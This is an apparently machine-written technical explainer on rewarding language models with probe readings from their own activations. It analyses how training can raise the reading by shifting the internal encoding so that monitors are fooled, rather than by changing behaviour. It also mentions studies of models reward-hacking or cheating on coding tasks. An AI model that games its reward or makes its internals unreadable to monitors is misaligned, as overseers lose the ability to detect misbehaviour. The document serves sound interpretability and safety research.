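# Whether gradient descent raises a reward read from a model's own activations by changing the encoding or the behavior

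## Rewarding a model for what its own activations say

A self-read reward is a training reward calculated from an AI model's own activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. A small function, called a readout or probe, uses the activations to estimate how strongly a concept, such as factual accuracy or human flourishing, is present in a text. Training then adjusts the model to raise that estimate. Most rewards instead come from outside the model, for example when human raters score its answers or a program counts how many tests its code passes.

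The accuracy estimate read from a model's activations can rise because the model starts to write more accurate text, as its developers wanted. It can also rise because training changes how the network encodes accuracy, which gives the same text a higher estimate without changing what the model writes. Which of these happens depends on the details of the training method, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether to train models this way at all.

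### From activations to a reading

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. For example, a middle layer computes a vector h at the end of the sentence "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". This vector contains thousands of numbers, each of which depends on the whole sentence and may have no meaning by itself.

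The simplest readout is linear. It consists of a vector w as long as h, and it returns

r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

usually with a constant b added. The value r is the reading. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and r measures how far h lies along it. With two numbers in place of thousands, w = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (1, 2) give a reading of 2.0, while h = (1, −2) gives −0.4.

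Researchers find w from texts they have labeled for the concept. Suppose the concept is "this claim has factual support". They have the model write many claims, check each one, run the texts back through the network and record h at a chosen layer. Logistic regression then picks the w and b that bring 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) as close as possible to 1 on the supported claims and to 0 on the others. A cruder method sets w to the average h of the supported claims minus the average h of the unsupported ones. It did as well as a trained classifier in work by Marks and Tegmark (2024), according to the survey of earlier research in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). Neither method changes the model's own weights.

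Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built readouts of this kind for long answers. They used web search to mark the tokens in a model's text that belonged to fabricated entities, then fitted linear probes to predict those marks in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and graded each one using web search, and the researchers fitted readouts to reproduce the grades. These readouts combine activations from all the tokens of a claim and are a little more complicated than w·h, but still very small compared with the model.

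A readout can do well on texts like those it was fitted to and fail badly on others. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports values above 0.95 for linear probes within their own domain, and good transfer among five types of truth. But a probe fitted to one kind of lying, which the paper calls expectation-inverted, scored about 0.28 on those five types, well below chance. A probe fitted to all the domains did well on all of them. Performance also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. This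 problem disappeared in the middle layers.

So the reading is a proxy even before the model is trained on it, and a reward based on it will also reinforce text that the readout gets wrong.

### Why anyone would reward a reading

The most practical reason to read rewards from activations is cost. Checking factual claims takes a search for every claim, and reinforcement learning samples many answers. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their readouts cost about one ninetieth as much as the grader for each attempted correction that earned a reward.

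An ordinary reward model, a second network that predicts the grader's verdict, would save money as well. Prasad and colleagues argue for using activations instead because a large reward model can fit a limited set of grades in many ways, some of which go wrong on new text. A tiny readout has far less freedom, since it mostly has to pick among distinctions that the network already represents. These can include distinctions the model fails to express. Prasad and colleagues cite work in which models internally track a concept that they cannot accurately put into words. Their argument requires the model to represent the concept already, and little of it concerns what happens to that representation once training acts on it.

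Some requirements are also hard to state in terms of outputs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but whether the score depends on gender is a fact about the model's internal computation. They propose specifying what a model should do in terms of its internal representations, arguing that larger models encode abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read.

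The hope that a trained network already contains the concept its designers want predates these experiments. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like designs for AI, described a plan for a hypothetical system whose two main parts are a world-model, which holds its concepts and beliefs, and a value function, which scores each thought or plan. The designers let the system learn until it has a concept of human flourishing. They then find the activations that correspond to the concept, perhaps by checking which ones occur when the system watches a video in which someone says "human flourishing". Finally, they edit the value function to give those activations a very high score, and the system then judges its plans by how strongly they evoke human flourishing.

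Byrnes offered this as a mediocre plan that he could not rule out, and he conceded that it could fail in several ways. The activations might stand for "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so he wanted further interpretability work to confirm the concept before the edit. He also considered the objection that the system might alter itself to believe that flourishing was everywhere. He answered that a plan to do so is itself a thought, which the system would score badly because its present values oppose self-deception. That answer is reasonable for changes a system chooses, but the training algorithm applies gradient updates from outside, without consulting the model's values.

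Seth Herd generalised the idea in 2024 under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". Designers would let a system learn about the world by any effective method, pause it, and pick its goal from the representations it had formed, instead of building up a goal through many rewarded examples. He compared this to teaching an alien the meaning of kindness. One can show it examples and hope, or read its mind a little and call out "that!" when it thinks of the right thing. Herd counted Byrnes's plan as one instance and giving a language-model agent its goals in plain words as another, though the latter doesn't involve reading activations.

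Both proposals differ from training on a probe. Byrnes proposes a single edit to the part that evaluates thoughts, leaving the part that contains them unchanged. Herd presented his approach as an alternative to reinforcement learning. A self-read reward shares their premise that the model already contains the concept, but it adds thousands of weight updates that optimize the reading. Herd noted that the working meaning of a representation changes if any part of the network continues to learn, as the network does under a self-read reward.

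### One set of weights, two things that depend on it

Training proceeds by gradient steps. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how much the training objective would change if that weight rose slightly, and then it moves every weight a little way in the direction that improves the objective. Writing θ for all the weights, J for the objective and η for a small step size, the update is

θ_new = θ + η ∇J(θ).

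The calculation uses only the slope at the current weights. It does not distinguish wanted ways of raising J from unwanted ones unless the objective does.

Now let J be the average reading over the texts x that the model writes:

J = Σₓ p(x) · r(x).

"Behavior" here means the probability p(x) that the model writes each text x, and the reading r(x) is w·h(x). When the model reads its own text, the same weights determine both p(x) and h(x), so training can raise J by making texts with high readings more likely or by raising the readings of texts the model already writes. The texts that become more likely may contain the concept, or they may only get readings as if they did. In the two-number example, a false claim with h = (1, −2) had a reading of −0.4. If an update moves h for that claim to (1, 0), the reading rises to 0.8, though the claim's wording is unchanged and it is still false.

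The worry is that training may change the measurement instead of the thing it measures. This can happen without any intent to conceal, so Fel and colleagues call it "circumvention" and avoid the word "obfuscation", which suggests such an intent.

Developers can train on a reading in two main ways. They can differentiate through the readout, computing how each weight affects the reading of a text and adjusting the weights to raise it directly. Or they can use the reading only as a score in reinforcement learning. A policy gradient then makes sampled texts more or less likely according to their scores, without computing how the weights affect the reading of a given text.

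Either method usually comes with some restraint on how far the model may move. A common one is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. If q(x) is the reference model's probability for x, then

KL = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

and training raises J − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of models that cheat on programming tasks, shows such an arrangement in use. Its experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a task reward minus a multiple of a probe's score for cheating, with a KL penalty toward the original model at β = 0.1, and at a thousandth of that strength in one variant. The minus sign is there because cheating is a concept to suppress; for factual support the reading would enter with a plus.

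The KL penalty depends only on the model's output probabilities, so a weight change that alters the activations h but leaves every p(x) unchanged does not increase the penalty, however much it changes the reading.

### The warning, and the case for doing the research anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the danger in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts on its site. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarised the problem as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He was describing training that tries to lower a detector's reading, but the same argument applies to a reward for factual support,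 where training tries to raise the reading. Yudkowsky asserts that both effects occur but doesn't estimate their relative size, which a developer would need to know.

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, turned the warning into a prohibition. He called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on the final output, because they need the tools that inspect a model's internals to detect misbehavior. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) quotes both men and agrees with them about straightforward versions of the technique for language models, but argues that a system that updates its beliefs and desires separately would avoid the most obvious failure.

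The most direct case for this research is Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for what developers want. Developers generally accept such pressure on a model's behavior and frown on it for the model's written reasoning. He sees no fundamental reason why internals must be off limits, and thinks whether they should be depends on facts not yet established. He also gives a rough argument about when the pressure does harm, based on gradient descent's tendency to take the easiest route. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust, but if there is another acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the alternative is to adopt.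 Nanda offers this as an intuition that experiments should check.

A commenter on Nanda's post raised a good objection. Safety researchers want to test a model's honesty with a detector that was never used in training, and once training has put pressure on outputs and written reasoning, the internals are the last place left to look. If training uses the internals too and the bad behavior seems to vanish, one obvious explanation is that the internals have become unreadable. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any such method that proved useful unless someone had already shown that it did damage. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that a linear probe may break while a nonlinear probe, or a probe for a different concept, still works. He also doubted that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as that kind of test.

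Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers produced both *Features as Rewards* and the paper by Fel and colleagues, has a commercial stake in the answer. Its 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, acknowledges the fear that if developers backpropagate through a probe, "the model will simply learn to fool the probe". It says that naive implementations do fail in this way, but that fairly simple modifications held up in the company's own experiments. To keep an independent check, Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This works only if the two sets do not fail together, and tools that read the same activations might. Nanda listed as open questions whether training against a probe would also break other kinds of interpretability tool, and whether a fresh probe fitted to the finished model would work.

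## Three reasons a reading can rise, and how to tell them apart

A higher average reading doesn't by itself show which of the three possible causes raised it. Telling them apart requires a few extra measurements, most of which take little work.

### What counts as each

"More of the concept" means that outputs containing the concept become more likely. Imitation means that outputs that lack the concept but still get a high reading become more likely. For example, a fabricated study with a plausible title and a precise date might be an imitation. Both change p(x). An encoding shift changes r(x), because the new weights give the same text a different reading.

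Training changes neither the words of a fixed text nor the evidence for its claims, so it can't change whether those claims are supported. If the reading on that text rises during training, the encoding must have shifted. This argument works only for concepts that are properties of the text. A reading for "the model believes this claim" could rise on the same text because training changed the model's beliefs.

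An encoding shift can also make a reading more accurate, as when the readout used to give 0.3 to a well-supported claim and now gives it 0.8. If the old reading was already accurate or too high, the rise is a distortion.

People who measure quality of life by questionnaire have a similar problem, which they call response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as any case where change in the thing being measured does not fully explain the change in the scores. In their example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then goes through the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3 because their idea of a 10 has changed.

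### Dividing up the gain

Write p_old and r_old for the output probabilities and readings before training, and p_new and r_new for those after it. Then

change in average reading = Σₓ (p_new − p_old) · r_old + Σₓ p_new · (r_new − r_old).

When the products are multiplied out, the two p_new · r_old terms cancel, leaving the new average minus the old one. The first sum is the part due to changed outputs, and the second is the part due to changed encoding. Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) derives it in this form for any population whose members have frequencies and measurable properties. *Price's equation made clear* points out that it is an identity and predicts nothing. It holds for every training run, so we can use it to divide up a gain that has already happened, but not to forecast how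 the next run will raise the reward.

Here is an invented example with three kinds of output. "Plain" outputs lack factual support and get a low reading at the start.

| Output | Old frequency | New frequency | Old reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Imitation | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average reading starts at 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.470 and ends at 0.695, a gain of 0.225. The reading changed only for the plain outputs, so the encoding shift contributes 0.35 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.07.

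The other 0.155 comes from the changed frequencies. Because these sum to 1, the increases in genuine and imitation outputs had to replace plain ones. The frequency of genuine outputs rose by 0.05, and each has an old reading 0.7 above a plain output's, which adds 0.035. The frequency of imitations rose by 0.20, and each has an old reading 0.6 above a plain output's, which adds 0.12. So about a sixth of the total gain comes from the behavior the developer wanted, and more than half comes from imitation.

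The identity has a second version, which weights the change in readings by the old frequencies and the change in frequencies by the new readings. It is equally exact, and it gives a different split:

| Weights on the change in readings | More of the concept | Imitation | Encoding shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequencies | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Old frequencies | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average of the two | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

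The encoding shift accounts for under a third of the gain in the top row and over half in the middle row, even though both rows describe the same training run. The shares differ because the reading shifted on the plain outputs, which became rarer during training and so count for more under the old frequencies.

Demographers have worked with this ambiguity since the 1950s. Evelyn Kitagawa wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different age mixes, and how much from different death rates at the same age. She used average weights, like the bottom row of the table, and also offered a version that reports the interaction between the two as a third component (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). In the example above, the interaction would be −0.05, with 0.155 for the changed outputs and 0.12 for the encoding. None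 of these conventions is the correct one, so anyone who publishes a split has to say which they used.

Percentages cause more trouble when the parts have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity center in Kazakhstan, divided a fall of 7.56 deaths per 1,000 into −8.01 from lower mortality at a given birthweight and +0.45 from a less favorable mix of birthweights. The researchers had earlier credited about 95% of the improvement to the first part, but withdrew the figure because they had calculated it from the absolute sizes of the two parts without defining the calculation. The same mistake would be easy to make with a model whose outputs get worse while its encoding shifts upward, so it is safer to publish the amounts. Measuring at many checkpoints and adding up the pieces also helps, because the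 frequencies barely change between checkpoints and the conventions nearly agree.

### Swapping models and texts

A developer can measure the encoding shift without sorting outputs into types. The developer saves the old weights, has the new model answer a fixed set of prompts, and runs those answers through the old model with the same readout. In the example, the old model would give them an average of 0.625. The rise from 0.470 to 0.625 is due to changed outputs, and the rise from 0.625 to 0.695 is the encoding shift. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use this difference between trained and original activations to track what they call representation drift. Running the old model's answers through the new model instead gives an average of 0.590 and an encoding shift of 0.12 rather than 0.07, so the size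 of the shift depends on a convention about which model's answers to re-read.

Questionnaire researchers have a version of this called the "then-test", which Howard and colleagues proposed in 1979. People rate themselves after a course or treatment and then immediately rate how they were before it, so that both ratings use the same standard. The second rating depends on memory, which can be biased, whereas a developer can rerun the old model exactly.

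It also helps to take readings from both models on a fixed set of labeled texts. A developer can use the labels to tell whether the shift is a distortion, by checking whether readings rose on unsupported claims or only on supported ones that used to score too low. Both models have to receive identical input. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fed prompts in as raw text, without the usual chat formatting, so that each base model and its successors processed the same tokens. A fixed set can still miss a shift that affects only the kind of text the new model has started to write, so it doesn't replace re-reading the new outputs.

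Neither comparison separates genuine outputs from imitations, because both kinds of output have high readings in the old model too. To separate them, the developer has to check a sample of outputs without using the readout, such as by looking up each claim. In the example, this check would show that supported outputs had risen from 30% to 35% of the total, and that the unsupported share of outputs with high readings had risen from 25% to 46%. Ideally, the check should differ from the method that produced the readout's training labels. A readout fitted to another model's grades, as in the work of Prasad and colleagues, may inherit the grader's mistakes. A false claim that benefits from one of those mistakes would then get a high reading and also pass a check by the same grader.

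The old readout may also be less accurate on the new outputs simply because their style is unfamiliar. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes fitted on textbook-style text to detect correct medical answers lost 0.095 AUROC on average on three other writing styles. The arithmetic of the split still holds then, but the old readings are a weaker measure of factual support, so it is harder to call a shift away from them a distortion.

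The reward may not have caused the shift, because encodings also move under other kinds of training. Tsatsos compared four base models with successors trained from them, either as chat models or to imitate a reasoning model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, though none of this training rewarded a probe's reading. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared directions before and after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found an average cosine of about 0.45, or roughly 63 degrees. In some reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, however, the direction had hardly moved. Because the shift varies so much, the sensible comparison is a control run of the same length that leaves the readout out of the reward.

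### A higher level or a weaker distinction

An encoding shift could raise the average reading by 0.07 because plain outputs move closer to genuine ones, as in the example, or because every reading rises by 0.07. A uniform rise doesn't change any comparison between texts, and subtracting a constant undoes it. But if unsupported claims rise to the same readings as supported ones, the readout no longer separates them, and subtracting a constant can't restore the difference.

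A uniform rise in scores doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how the readout ranks texts. It does change accuracy at a fixed threshold, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) notes, because accuracy also depends on where the scores lie. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models on logic puzzles and rewarded one of the two possible answers without requiring a valid proof. In some runs, the models came to give that answer nearly every time. In one run, a probe fitted before training had an accuracy of 50.8% on the trained model, close to chance, though its AUROC was 0.916. The probe still ranked most pairs correctly, but the scores had moved relative to its threshold. The reward in this experiment didn't involve the probe either.

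Resetting the threshold is the obvious repair, and it often works. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reset the threshold of a probe that detects harmful prompts to the 95th percentile of harmless prompts' scores. Accuracy improved for many of the tested combinations of model and layer but fell for some.

### Fitting a new readout

Refitting a probe is mainly useful for checking whether a model still represents information that the old probe can no longer find. In Bottman and Oblomkov's run, a new probe fitted to the trained model reached 97.5% accuracy. The model still represented the right answer in a form a linear probe could find, so the old probe's failure didn't show that the information was gone.

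The angle between the old and new directions isn't enough to show why a reading rose. If the concept's direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old linear readout keeps cos θ of the separation between the two classes, which is still 0.82 at 35 degrees. Tsatsos's probes kept even more than this formula predicts on the models that had imitated a reasoning model, and their AUROC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.027 on any successor.

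If the refitted linear readout fails as well, the concept may still be there in another form. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original monitor: reusing the old readout, refitting a linear one, fitting a nonlinear one, trying a different layer, and having a different model read the inputs and outputs. To show why the order matters, they tried to remove information about the background from one layer of an image model that classifies birds. The original direction then scored an AUROC of 0.44 at detecting the background and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. Success at the fifth level is weaker evidence, because a separate model may recognize the concept from the text even if the trained model doesn't represent it.

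A good refit doesn't prove that the readout detects the concept itself. On test prompts from other benchmarks, Tsatsos's harm probes beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 AUROC, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A refit also can't show that the model uses the information when it writes.

### Pushing on the activations

A steering test checks whether the model uses a direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, and checks whether the outputs change in the way expected for the concept. Random directions serve as controls, since any large enough push will change the outputs somehow. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for answer correctness on 200 questions and steered six models with it on 617 others. On Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative push to the strongest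 positive one had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, while the control directions had no statistically significant effect.

A failed steering test is much harder to interpret, since a direction can detect a concept very well and still be poor at changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They scaled each push to disturb the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could score better just by being more disruptive. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference between class averages than the best direction for detection was. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions, found that the direction with the strongest linear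 separation scored only 0.156 on its measure of steering success, compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes.

One explanation is that probes pick up patterns that predict the concept but have little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118% across four models, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So when pushing along the readout's direction does nothing, the model may still represent the concept and use it through other directions.

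A successful steering test shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But steering toward "factually supported" might produce claims that are true or claims that only sound well sourced, so the experimenter has to check the steered outputs by the same independent means as any other outputs.

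## How much the activations can change while the outputs stay the same

Training can raise the reading without changing behavior only if the activations can change while the output probabilities stay the same. People often argue that large networks allow many such changes, because their activations have thousands of dimensions and their outputs depend on few of them.

### Counting dimensions

The argument requires four premises: (1) the outputs depend on only k of the d directions in activation space, (2) the readout's direction w has no special relation to those k directions, (3) some change in the weights can move the activations along the other d − k directions, and (4) training that rewards a higher reading will make that change.

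The first two premises are enough to calculate how much of the readout w lies in directions that affect the outputs. Suppose the outputs depend only on the first k coordinates of h. Scale w so that w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d² = 1. If w points in a random direction, each square has the same expected value, 1/d, so the first k add up to k/d on average. With k = 400 and d = 4,096, about 10% of the readout's squared length is in directions that affect the outputs. This share varies little between random readouts, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

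The shortest change to h that raises the reading by 1 is a move of length 1 along w, which disturbs the outputs a little. In this linear model, a change that uses only the neutral coordinates leaves the outputs unchanged and has length 1.05, only 5% longer. A change confined to the 400 coordinates that affect the outputs would have to be 3.2 times as long as the move along w.

### Rotating the coordinates

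Many real networks, though nonlinear, produce exactly the same outputs if all the activations are rotated and every weight that takes them as input is adjusted to undo the rotation. In the earlier two-number example, h = (1, 2) and w = (0.8, 0.6) gave a reading of 2.0. If the next layer has weights u = (3, 1), it computes u·h = 5. A quarter turn changes h to (−2, 1) and u to (−1, 3). The next layer still computes 5, but the fixed readout now returns −1.0.

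Some sources state the trick for any invertible matrix A. One layer outputs Ah instead of h, and the next layer's weights include A⁻¹ to cancel A. A commenter in an online argument about training on probes described it this way, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) derives this version for a layer without normalization.

Most current language models use normalization, which rules out most of these matrices. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each activation vector by its length (up to a constant) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate. Then (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), and dividing by the length and applying A⁻¹ gives 0.79 times what normalizing (1, 2) directly would give. For (2, 1) the factor is 0.54. Because the factor differs from text to text, no fixed weight can correct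 it. Rotations avoid this problem because they don't change lengths, so rotating before dividing by the length gives the same result as rotating after. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) also uses this lemma.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call this "computational invariance" and prove it for whole transformers with RMSNorm. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so the same rotation has to apply from the first embedding to the final output. The next weight matrix can absorb RMSNorm's learned scales. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by rewriting such models in RMSNorm form. Their proof assumes that each block's output is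 added directly to the sum. If a model normalizes that output again and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, most rotations no longer preserve the model's outputs, because there is no weight matrix between the scale and the sum to absorb the rotation.

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of coordinates. For d = 4,096, this is 8,386,560 parameters, about half as many as an arbitrary d × d matrix has.

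The figure of 8.4 million parameters overstates the danger to a single readout. Rotating the activations by Q and reading them with w gives the same value as reading the original activations with w rotated the opposite way. The rotation can therefore only replace the readout with another direction of the same length, which can be specified with 4,095 numbers. The average reading is highest when the new direction points along the average activation. There is no particular reason to expect that direction to separate supported claims from unsupported ones, so a rotation that maximizes the reward could easily ruin the readout. A developer could restore the old accuracy by refitting the readout, since the rotation only moves the information.

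Doubling every embedding and every block output also leaves the model's outputs almost exactly the same, because the next normalization divides out the factor of two. The small difference comes from the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The reward read from the activations doubles, unless the readout normalizes them first.

### Directions that barely affect the outputs

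Rotating the activations requires changing nearly every weight matrix in the network together. Based on the linear model, it seems easier to shift the activations in a way that has no effect on the later layers with their current weights.

The last layer is the simplest place to look for a displacement of the activations that leaves the outputs the same. A single matrix, the unembedding, converts the layer's activations (after a final normalization) into logits, the scores that determine the token probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a displacement that did only this would leave the outputs exactly the same. But if every displacement in the d-dimensional activation space changes the logits, at most one direction can do this. That condition can hold because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

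Directions that barely affect the outputs might be good enough, and the obvious candidates are the ones that move the logits least. Xu tested these in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families (*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, 2026). For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the final activation's component in the weakest 5% of directions with that component's average over other documents. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

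This can happen because most tokens are implausible in a given context, and changing their logits makes no difference to the prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends largely on the gap between "cup" and "glass". The weakest directions account for much of the gap between leading candidates. The change in probabilities exceeded the random one in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Still, anyone who used the effect on the logits to find neutral directions would have picked some of the least neutral ones.

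Changes to the activations that leave the outputs exactly the same should be even rarer at earlier layers. A change there stays in the running sum unless a later block cancels it, and every later block also takes it as input. The outputs would stay exactly the same only if the change had no effect on what any later block contributes to them, or if those effects canceled.

Changes to the activations that barely affect the output become more common, though, because damping compounds from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small displacement at one layer changes the activations at the next. They summarized each result as an effective rank, a count of directions weighted by how strongly each passes through. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about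 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and about 42 after it, so training produces much of the bottleneck. But the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretch in a single layer of Llama was finite, mostly between a hundred and a million, which means the weakest directions shrink a great deal but don't vanish.

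These figures describe the effect on the final activations. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measured the effect on the output probabilities, which matter more here. If v is a direction of length 1, moving h a small distance α along it changes the next-token probabilities by approximately

KL ≈ (α²/2) · vᵀGv,

where the matrix G combines the Jacobian from activations to logits with the current token probabilities. The *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* experiments found that this sensitivity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions across four models, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers. Llama-3.1-8B had the 47, and using that as k would put a random readout's share at just over 1% instead of 10%.

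However, the effective number, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of G, can be much smaller than the number of directions that have some effect. One eigenvalue of 10 and a thousand of 0.01 would give an effective number of about 4, although all 1,001 directions have some effect and the weak ones account for half the total sensitivity. There may also be no natural cutoff for counting directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fits power laws to the strengths of directions between the middle and last blocks of four models. A power law falls steadily without reaching zero, so k depends on how small an effect one treats as zero.

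### Random directions and meaningful ones

A slope describes the effect of a small change in the activations, and larger changes can have a different effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early-layer activations toward chosen directions by increasing angles and measured how much a late layer's activations changed. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the test on five other models. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew at larger angles. Rotating toward directions for concepts such as wealth or gender had a larger effect than rotating toward random directions. When they measured the change in output probabilities instead, the output was up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others.

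They also found that an even mixture of two concept directions had less effect than either one alone, after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity. By their fitted formula, a displacement along the mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect. Spreading a displacement over two concepts therefore makes it only slightly easier to raise a reading unnoticed.

The results of comparisons with random directions depend on how those directions are chosen. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, outputs were more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions, even random directions adjusted to vary as activations do. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that outputs' sensitivity to the errors of a tool for decomposing activations, which had seemed abnormal, was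 not abnormal when compared with a better random baseline.

Even a random direction can change the outputs if the activations move far enough along it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the size of real features, and 36, 30 and 20 of them, respectively, passed its test for an effect. None produced the assistant-like behavior under study.

 

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the neutral share directly, at about 94% of directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the estimate deserves little weight. They base it on how activations vary over 200 prompts, which can't reveal variation in more than 200 dimensions even if the outputs depend on more. The Llama figure also doesn't match the paper's own formula, which gives 98.6% for the reported rank of 57. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that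 the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the outputs.

Their steering experiments are more informative. They added a random direction at right angles to a steering vector, and automatic classifiers for traits such as formality detected little difference in the text. But the logits moved a lot. For truthfulness on Qwen, the random direction shifted them by 118, compared with 113 for the steering vector itself. The probabilities can therefore change even when a classifier detects little difference in the text, and a KL penalty would register that change.

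### A fitted readout

A developer fits w to separate supported claims from unsupported ones, so its direction isn't random. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, fitted probes had 37.6% more effect on the outputs than random directions of the same length, and differences between class averages had 90.4% more. In the linear model, the effect grows with the square root of the readout's share, so these figures would raise the share from 10% to roughly 18% and 35%. If k is 47, they would raise the share to about 2% and 4%. Fitting therefore reduces how much the activations can change while the outputs stay the same, but by less than half.

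Sadeghi and Becker explain why a fitted probe can differ so much from the difference between the class averages. The standard formula for the best linear separator divides out the variation within each class. Suppose the averages of the two classes differ by 1 in both coordinates, and the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The formula then gives weights in the ratio 0.25 to 4, so the second coordinate counts sixteen times as much. This weighting is sensible for detection, but it lets a small displacement in a coordinate that normally varies little change the reading a lot.

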